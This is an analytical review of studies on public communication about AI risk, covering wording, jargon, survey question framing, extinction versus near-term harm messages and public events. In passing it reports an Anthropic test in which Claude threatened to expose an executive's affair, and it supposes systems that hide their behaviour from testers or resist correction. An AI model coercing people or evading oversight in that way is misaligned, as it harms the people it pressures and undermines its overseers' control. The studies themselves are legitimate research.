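The Doomsday packet contained parts of a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and a report by Anthropic on artificial tests in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37).

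Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible, but the Doomsday condition is weak evidence for it. The researchers did not edit those articles, which differed from the others in topic, tone, sources and probably human-like wording. The comparison shows that something about these articles changed people's answers, but not which feature did. To identify it, researchers have to compare messages about AI risk with each other.

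They also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, not with those of a group that had read something else. This is a problem for the inconclusive result on loss of control, because the questions before and after reading were different. Beforehand, people judged statements that are easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged more alarming ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were harder to accept.

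The other packets can serve as a rough comparison. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points on average among people who read about language models, but by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers. The Doomsday articles may therefore have raised fear of losing control by about 0.2 points, but the switch to harder questions hid the increase. The gap is larger compared with people who read about recommendation systems, but they may have been picturing a film service when they answered. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, so it is only a reason to doubt that the articles had no effect on this fear.

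The same check strengthens the other two results. Faith in safety testing rose slightly in the four other groups and fell only among the Doomsday readers, although these questions had also changed. The question about society was the same both times, and only the Doomsday readers became more negative. After reading three alarming articles, some of them may have guessed what the researchers expected. The researchers also did not question them again a week later.

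Participants also described one picture of a conversation with a chatbot before reading and a different one afterward, to test whether reading human-like language led them to use it. A language model counted the human-like phrases in each description, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Doomsday readers used more such phrases the second time. The paper calls this strong evidence of a change, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, below the threshold of 3 in the paper's appendix, so the result is inconclusive. The difference between the pictures may also have affected the words participants used.

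The comparison between the two versions of the language-model articles gave a clearer result, favouring no difference by a factor of about 18. People who had just read that models "think" were apparently no more likely to write that way themselves. For recommendation systems, the evidence was inconclusive.

### Longer exposure and misunderstanding

The task took participants 38 minutes on average. Most of them had used a chatbot, and they had probably heard for years that AI thinks and learns. Seven pages may be too few for careful wording to undo that or for human-like wording to add to it. A better test of what critics fear would compare schools that taught about AI in different terms for a year, but it would be expensive, and the pupils would still hear the usual words at home.

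Small effects might also build up over time. In one of the crime experiments, the metaphor influenced what information people wanted to see next. A person who thinks of AI as a mind might likewise choose articles about conscious machines, and each one might strengthen the idea. Hou and colleagues mention repeated exposure as a possibility, but their experiment could not test it.

The experiments on human-like wording also mostly measured trust and opinion, but the critics' basic complaint is that the words cause misunderstanding. Hou and colleagues gave participants a short test after each article, but only to exclude those who had not read carefully. One question was what kind of neural network language models are based on, and a reader could correctly answer "transformer models" without knowing what a transformer is.

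The neutral version of the language-model packet may have been harder to follow than the human-like one. Each version went to 200 people, and 175 remained in the analysis for the human-like version, compared with 162 for the neutral one. This difference could also be due to chance. "The model answers" is shorter and more familiar than "the model outputs an answer", so a writer who removes every human-like verb may lose some readers.

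Better questions would test for the specific mistakes that critics expect. Researchers could ask readers of each version whether a model that gives a false answer must know the true one, or whether firmly telling it to be honest would stop it from ever making things up. If readers of the human-like version said yes more often, that would be evidence that the wording misleads people, even if both groups trusted AI equally.

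## Experiments on technical names, jargon and question wording

Emily Tucker stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" because she feared it made the technology seem more capable than it is. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether a name can have such effects. They compared what people thought of ten names that researchers had used for systems that make decisions or help people make them.

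### Ten names for a decision-making system

In the first experiment, 397 English speakers, most of them British, each saw one of the ten names and no description of any system. They rated statements about the named system, such as "is controllable by humans" or "has intentions", on a five-point scale. The table compares the other names with "artificial intelligence". The last column gives the share of the variation in ratings that the names explain.

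| Quality | Rated higher than "artificial intelligence" | Rated lower | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | computer, computer program, algorithm, automated system, technical system | robot, sophisticated statistical model | 44% |
| Tangible | computer, robot | algorithm, machine learning, technical system, decision support system, sophisticated statistical model | 36% |
| Capable | none reported | algorithm, machine learning, automated system, decision support system, sophisticated statistical model | 18% |
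| Controllable | computer, computer program, robot | none reported | 14% |
| Human-like | none reported | most other names, especially computer and computer program | 14% |
| Complex | none reported | computer, automated system, decision support system | 11% |

The largest differences mostly reflect what the words mean. People can touch a computer but not an algorithm, so rating computers as more tangible only shows that they understood the words. The ratings for control are more relevant to AI risk. Participants thought humans could control computer programs, and even robots, more easily than artificial intelligence. A company may therefore make its trained model sound more manageable by calling it a "computer program". But participants weren't judging a particular system, so the experiment can't show which name gives people a more accurate idea of a system.

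The same people then judged whether the thing they had read about would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and assessing job interviews. The name made no significant difference to these judgments. On a five-point scale, each name's average was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence", while the averages for two of the tasks, identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness, were 1.73 points apart. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to treat every name as meaning "not a human".

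In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a decision-maker assigned him a machine part to check in a factory. In the other, the decision-maker rated his performance in a call centre from recordings of his calls. The story called the decision-maker either "a manager" or one of six names for a system, and was otherwise unchanged. This tests naming better than the first experiment did, because everyone who read the factory version judged the same decision.

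Overall, people thought the decision fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted an "algorithm", a "sophisticated statistical model" and a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". But the names had no effect on a longer set of seven questions about whether the procedure was just. No name did best for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings of any system for judging phone calls and the least favourable for assigning factory work. Only about 44 people read each combination of name and story, so some of these details might not hold up if the experiment were repeated.

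Langer and colleagues think that names may help explain why earlier studies of automated decisions disagree. In one study, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring. In another, they preferred an "AI technology" to a human for selecting applicants. This is possible, but it would mean that people view "AI" more favorably than an "algorithm", and in the new experiment they trusted the "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence".

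The results also complicate Tucker's case. As she feared, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than an algorithm or machine learning. But if a newspaper replaced "AI" with "algorithm", its readers might think the technology less capable and trust its decisions more.

### Jargon and ease of reading

Most people have heard of "artificial intelligence", but a text about AI risk may also contain terms they have never met, such as "instrumental convergence", which writers usually define. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, Shulman, Dixon and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding definitions works. They had 650 adults read three paragraphs, one each about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of biological material. About half read versions with jargon, and the rest read versions without it.

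Jargon made the paragraphs harder to read, even when the researchers defined the terms. Readers who saw jargon identified less with the scientific community, which in turn affected how interested they said they were and how well they thought they understood science. Hillary Shulman, quoted in Social Science Space's *jargon may be even worse for communicating complexity than you thought* (2020), says that definitions come too late. By then, readers have noticed that they are struggling and "already feel like that this message isn't for them."

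Jargon may also make people argue with a text. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) found that jargon increased resistance to persuasion. The two papers come from the same four researchers and both report 650 participants, so they may describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In Ohio State University's *the use of jargon kills peoples interest in science politics*, Shulman says that people who find a text easier to read are more likely to support the technology it describes. If so, jargon in an advertisement for AI should make readers less keen on AI, and jargon in a warning about AI should make them less worried.

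None of this measures comprehension. Researchers call the ease of reading "processing fluency", which means how little effort a reader feels they need to make sense of a message. A person can feel at ease with a sentence and still get it wrong. Here are three descriptions of the agent that went to the coin's old place:

- The agent's learned objective was underdetermined by its training distribution.
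- Training rewarded the agent in a way that fitted two goals equally well, and it learned the wrong one.
- The agent got confused when the coin moved.

The second sentence means roughly the same as the first and is much easier to read. The third is easier still, but it is misleading because the agent went to the old spot competently. Someone who read only the third would probably say they had understood what happened. But they would expect a cleverer agent to be less confused and so fetch the coin. A cleverer agent might instead go to the same wrong place, only faster.

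Definitions could therefore be useful even though they didn't restore fluency. A reader may dislike stopping to learn what "training distribution" means and still be better able to predict what the agent will do. To test this, researchers would have to ask readers with and without definitions where the agent will go next time. Asking readers how well they understood is a poor substitute, because the feeling of effort that jargon produces may itself lower their ratings.

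Plain writing could also have the opposite fault, making readers so comfortable that they stop checking with experts. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes an experiment on such side effects, in which 1,192 participants read a text with more or less jargon. They reported, among other things, how far they agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. The researchers could not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon, and readers thought better of the author's integrity and good intentions when the text had less of it. This is a good reason to prefer the second description of the coin agent to the first. But plain wording doesn't protect readers from the third, since a dishonest or careless author can also write plainly.

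### Familiar words with technical meanings

A newcomer who reads "instrumental convergence" knows they need an explanation, but they may not realize that they also need one for "alignment", because it is an ordinary word and a sentence containing it seems to make sense already.

In the technical sense, a system is aligned with a person if it does what that person intends. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, similarly described AI safety partly as making systems better at "behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". News outlets tend to mention values or humanity instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says an Anthropic researcher's job is to make sure AI systems "align with human values". According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI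 catatrophe* (2026), no one knows how to keep AI's behaviour reliably "in line with human goals".

A newcomer may think of political parties that align with each other and conclude that the problem is to decide whose values an AI should have. That is a serious question, but answering it would not have helped the developers of the coin agent, who already knew what they wanted. The newcomer may also assume that an aligned system is good. But if "aligned" means doing what the operator wants, a system that helps a fraudster empty pensioners' bank accounts is aligned with the fraudster.

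"Superintelligence" usually means a system that is far better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. In everyday speech, "intelligent" means good at exams, and perhaps also wise. If people think of exams, the danger can seem silly, since professors are intelligent and don't rule the world. If they think of wisdom, they may expect a superintelligent system to see that killing people is wrong. The technical sense includes skill at planning and persuasion, which professors may lack, and doesn't specify the system's goals. Melanie Mitchell may be right that great intelligence requires something like human values, but she has to argue for that, because it isn't part of the definition.

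"AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. This sounds like the kind of intelligence a person has, so a newcomer may picture a human-like mind that will arrive on a particular day. But people who use the term set different thresholds for it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained human, and 22.3% said it already existed. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. For the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI had to outdo all but the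 top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median date, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, was 2050.

People who say "AGI already exists" and people who say "AGI in 2050" may agree about what today's systems can do and disagree about how much a system must do to count as AGI. A reader who sees only the two claims will probably think that one side knows nothing about AI. Astral Codex Ten separates the arrival of AGI from the job losses that the reader may expect to follow immediately. It gives only a 50% chance that AI would be doing even half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

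The meaning of a label can also change over time. The 2021 survey described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and more faithful to their operators' intentions, and found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted it to have a higher priority. By late 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks had nearly monopolised the term. Someone who sees the 68% figure today could easily mistake it for the share of researchers who feared extinction in 2021.

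These misreadings are guesses about how newcomers will interpret the terms, and a pollster could check them with questions that have right answers. For example, a poll could ask whether an AI that helps its owner commit fraud, exactly as the owner asked, is misaligned with its owner. Half of the respondents could see the word "misaligned" and the other half a plain paraphrase, such as "failing to do what its owner intended". If the people who saw the paraphrase made fewer mistakes, the word would be causing the confusion. If both groups did equally badly, the idea itself would be hard to understand.

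### When researchers expect machines to do everything

People who build AI know its vocabulary better than the public does, so one might expect the wording of a question to affect them less. A series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives a reason to doubt this. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals when machines will match people. It puts the question in two ways and gives each version to different participants. According to AI Impacts, the two milestones are:

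- high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers
- full automation of labor, when for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition of the project's survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, the researchers' combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines doing every task by 2042. The 50% date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years later.

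The two dates should be nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A surgeon reads scans, talks to patients, decides whether to operate, cuts and sews. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and everything that teachers, plumbers and judges do. The second milestone can therefore come no later than the first, so if the chance of the first by 2042 is 50%, the chance of the second by then must be at least 50%. The reverse is also true, or very nearly, because once machines can do every occupation, few tasks remain that human workers do better.

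Because different researchers answered the two questions, no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same population, so the difference between the questions is the most likely cause of the half-century gap. Other editions of the survey also found large gaps. In 2022 the gap was more than a century. In 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years. AI Impacts wrote of the 2023 results that the two questions had "as always" received very different answers.

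Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers aren't sure why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definitions and question wording may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things computers already do, such as writing code or translating a letter, while "every occupation" makes them think of priests, nurses and football players. They may then doubt that anyone would want a machine as a priest. That is a reasonable doubt about what society will accept, but the question is only whether such a machine could be built.

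Some of the precision in these dates also comes from the analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, so a date like 2098 depends partly on the choices they make in both steps. But the answers to both questions need the same analysis, so it isn't obvious why these choices would move one date so much further than the other.

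A journalist could accurately report from this survey either that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything within 20 years, or that they don't expect machines to be able to take over every job until the last few years of this century. The first statement would probably alarm readers more. As with polls of the public, a layperson who wants to know what experts think has to find out which question they answered.

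The survey has other weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and the answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. These problems affect both questions alike, so they weaken the survey's date estimates much more than its evidence about the effect of wording.

Researchers' answers don't change with every change of wording either. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that four versions of the question about human extinction got similar answers in 2023. In the newest edition of the survey, the general version asked for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the average answer was 18.3%. The average across three pooled versions of the question was 18.2%. The median answer to the general version rose from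 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Wording probably doesn't explain that rise, because AI Impacts keeps its questions much the same from one edition to the next.

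## Experiments on messages about extinction and about nearer harms

The Doomsday articles differed from the others in too many ways to show what had changed readers' minds. In other experiments, some people read warnings about extinction and others read warnings about jobs, bias or children. These experiments bear on a dispute among campaigners about whether warning people of extinction moves them at all, and whether it makes them care less about harm that AI is already doing.

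### The claim that extinction distracts

Critics of extinction warnings often say they distract from present harms. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which Emily Bender co-wrote, names wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by four researchers, argues that this distraction could happen because people and institutions have limited attention and money, so a new priority leaves less for the others.

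Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Each headline came with a short opening text. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content more than in style.

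Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits in up to three ways:

- capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it
- likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A dash means that the experiment did not include the question.

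| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 would result if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step on the five-point scale and the rest stayed where they were. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions, they also applied a stricter statistical test to guard against chance results. Only three figures in the table passed it: the two for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm.

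The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent evidence that they reduced concern about present harms. The best evidence that they did is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly failed the stricter test. The larger June experiment found no such drop.

In June, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. But the ratings don't measure worry directly. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the study, points out that biased decisions and misinformation already happen, so anyone should rate them as likelier than a catastrophe in the next ten years. Someone could give those ratings and still think extinction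 is the more important problem.

People also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took the existential outcomes literally. A ten-point scale may leave too little room at the top to show how much worse one outcome is than another.

### Whether institutions get distracted

A survey respondent can raise one rating without lowering another, but if a regulator with ten inspectors sends six to AI laboratories, only four can check hiring software, even if the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore counts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

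*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and then questions each one. One premise is that talk of extinction leads to hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and people then began to worry about where faster development would lead. Even if talk of extinction brought in money, anyone making the argument would still have to show that the money takes attention away from present harms.

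The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument but has said publicly that he was wrong. He changed his mind more than a year before the study appeared. He also doubts that distraction has happened among the groups that lobby governments. He says that since 2023, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is an informed judgement, but nobody has measured distraction among these groups as Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinion.

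Worry about present harms could also reduce worry about extinction. A reader of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* noticed that the study's conclusion doesn't rule this out. One group in the experiments read only about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the extinction headlines in their article.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

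Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have left concern about other harms unchanged but have also failed to make people act. They work for the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, and they want governments to reduce catastrophic risks. In their view, politicians act on what voters rank as important, and voters rank AI low. They advise campaigners to begin with harms that people can picture, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide. Public anger might then lead governments to introduce safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which they could extend to more dangerous systems.

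Trippenbach and colleagues base part of their case on psychological research showing that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things outside their own experience. That research was not about AI, and they acknowledge that they have no experiments showing that the same mechanisms operate with AI.

Their list of successful campaigns includes *The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war that doesn't fit easily. They say it moved the public because audiences could draw on pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, on their own memories of bombed cities. People also seem willing to think about extinction when a researcher asks. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority that deserves far more of society's resources.

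Trippenbach and colleagues gathered more direct evidence themselves. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

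Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition, and the one least likely to. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as the best 30 times and as the worst 20 times, it scores 10. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

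This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them works. One theme would finish last whether all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition or none did. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

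People may also wrongly predict what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran an experiment that included real action among its outcomes. Its plan, posted on the funding website Manifund, said that almost no research existed on how to mobilise people around AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the trial took place in March 2026 and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

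The 100 for environmental damage probably marks the top of the index, so neither it nor the 14 is a percentage of readers who were ready to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures.

The extinction message came last in both countries, which is fairly good evidence that it is a weak opening for a petition. It is less clear what campaigners should use instead, because the jobs message came first in the American test but well behind the environmental message in the British one, and the American test did not include an environmental message.

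The same essay claims that extinction warnings are losing ground. It says concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite that survey among polls in which such concern has held steady at about 60%.

### Why some campaigners want to say it plainly

People who want to talk openly about extinction can accept all these results and still object that a campaign about other harms may win the wrong law. For example, anger about chatbots and teenagers might lead a government to impose age limits, which would protect a 13-year-old but do nothing about a system that can copy itself to other computers and resist correction.

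A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* developed this objection. The commenter argued that people who think the real problem is a racist or addictive chatbot will look for ways to fix that fault, and may support building ever more powerful systems as long as those systems don't have it. Halting development would prevent or delay many of the nearer harms too, so a campaign that begins with extinction could help with both extinction and those harms.

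Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign might stall at age limits or content warnings, but they hope campaigners will keep linking each harm to the need for general rules. Their hope is reasonable for legal powers, because an inspector allowed to enter a laboratory to check a chatbot's effect on children could return to check something else. It is less reasonable for the tests, because a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would hide its behaviour from the people testing it.

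The effect of an extinction message also depends on the audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public campaigns, but reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used that message to win public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. A politician in an hour-long briefing can follow several steps of an argument, but someone who sees a petition in the street has perhaps 20 seconds and may sign it without learning anything about why anyone expects a catastrophe.

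### Short arguments and the one about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested whether short arguments for AI risk convince the public. Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* It covered about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

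In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer as before. To see whether the arguments pushed people up overall, count each person who moved up as +1, each who moved down as −1, and everyone else as 0. The average is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The margin of error depends on how widely these scores vary and on the number of people:

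- the standard deviation is √(0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05²), which is about 0.59
- dividing by √500 gives a standard error of about 0.026
- multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.052, or 5.2 points

The result is 5 points, give or take 5.2, so the true balance could be from slightly negative to about 10 points upward. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 points, from 24%.

Grace and Young tested ten real arguments and one control, so only about 45 people read each one. By the same calculation, the margin for a single argument is about 17 points, so a ranking of the arguments is only weak evidence. The three arguments that raised estimates most were about people and their tools. One was about the speed of change. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes another, that AI may speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to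 more people. The third was that AI gives some people enough power to bring about a future that others would find catastrophic.

Arguments about machines with the wrong goals, or about a cleverer species, ranked in the middle, and appeals to expert opinion did worst. The expert-opinion argument used 5% as an example of how seriously experts take extinction, but many participants had started well above that. A reader suggested that this explains the result, since someone who had said 20% and trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate.

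The control argument shared the other arguments' introduction about a threat to humanity, but said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Anyone who understood what the argument was supposed to prove should have seen that it gave no reason to expect a disaster. The control was therefore an unintended test of comprehension, which many readers seem to have failed. They may have been rating how believable the claim about music was.

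Counterarguments had a larger effect than the arguments. In an early round, each argument had objections listed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. After Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates tended to rise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

Another small test seems to show much larger effects, but it relied on people reporting a change in themselves to someone who had just shown them a warning. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes having 100 people read short explanations of catastrophic risk for about three minutes. Afterwards 79% said they had become more concerned, and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. Grace and Young instead asked for an estimate before and after, and only one person in five raised it. A few minutes may be too short to shift views, since *Views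 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found larger shifts at a Harvard discussion, among people who had chosen to attend.

### Short sentences that still need a specialist

One critic blamed the writing in the summaries that Grace and Young tested. The critic argued that someone shortening an argument can easily keep every step of the specialist's reasoning but cut whatever would help a newcomer follow it. The result has familiar words and short sentences, but only someone who already knows the argument can understand it.

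The summary of the argument about a cleverer species contains a good example. It says that "an orangutan uses a stick to control juice", that humans control the orangutan, and then asks whether orangutans would have been safe to invent humans. "Control" has a specialist's meaning here, roughly the ability to steer what happens, and the juice is a distraction. The critic's rewritten version goes roughly like this:

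> Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people are more powerful because they are more intelligent. People can destroy the forests where chimpanzees live, or put chimpanzees in zoos. Are chimpanzees better off because a more intelligent species exists?

The rewritten version is much easier to follow, but it drops the idea of invention from the comparison. One reader preferred the question about inventing humans, because people are now inventing AI and chimpanzees never invented anyone. Another reader raised the familiar objection that apes did not invent humans.

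Nobody has tested the rewritten version. A drama teacher who read the critic's examples guessed that ten of the hundred or so people he regularly met would understand them in 20 seconds. The critic imagines a newcomer explaining the argument back and judges whether the explanation would show that they had understood it. An experimenter could ask real newcomers to explain the argument back.

### Support for policies, and what lasts

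People can support a policy without accepting campaigners' argument for it. In the first of two rounds of message testing, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The messages were less successful at explaining why anyone should worry. They relied on warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

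Concern about a nearer harm doesn't require much knowledge either. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They measured what participants knew, which policies they wanted and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Pessimism about AI's effect on work was widespread, but participants knew few facts about it. People may therefore find a message about jobs easier to respond to without understanding it any better.

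These tests of AI warnings don't show how long the effects last. The best recent evidence on duration comes from persuasion on other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed an issue in writing with either an AI or a skilled human persuader. Researchers contacted them again in September 2026. Immediately after the conversation, the AI had moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points and the humans by 7.3. By September, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the humans' to 0.4 points (95% interval −1.1 to 1.9), so the humans' effect may have disappeared.

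A warning about AI might fade more slowly, because news such as the Hugging Face break-in can remind people of it. But if the 1.3-point rise that Grace and Young found shrank as much as the AI's effect did, only about 0.2 points would be left.

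## Reports of lay audiences given more time

Participants in the message experiments read for a few minutes and could not ask questions. Other people without technical training have spent longer on arguments about AI, at a public lecture, in organised discussions and in meetings with campaigners. This gave them a better chance of understanding the arguments, but the organisers mostly recorded their opinions of AI afterwards rather than what they could explain.

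### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares summarised the book in about 13 minutes. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected counterarguments beforehand. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

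*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses responses from the 89 people who completed optional, anonymous surveys both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

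The abstract emphasises the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change sound much larger. People had to choose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median could therefore only jump from one midpoint to another, and a few people moving to a neighbouring range could shift it by 20 points.

People who had heard little about the subject moved the most:

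| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern could mean that the newcomers learned something, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn, or that newcomers are easier to sway. The paper suggests that the experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, but the 20% who lowered their estimates were only two people. "Expert" referred to how much someone had heard or read about the arguments, not to whether they could program.

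The survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might have decided in hindsight that they had known only a little, which could explain some of the pattern.

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. People who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence, and the paper presents this as evidence that they had updated their beliefs. They probably had, but a skilled speaker with a bad argument could also leave an audience more worried and more confident.

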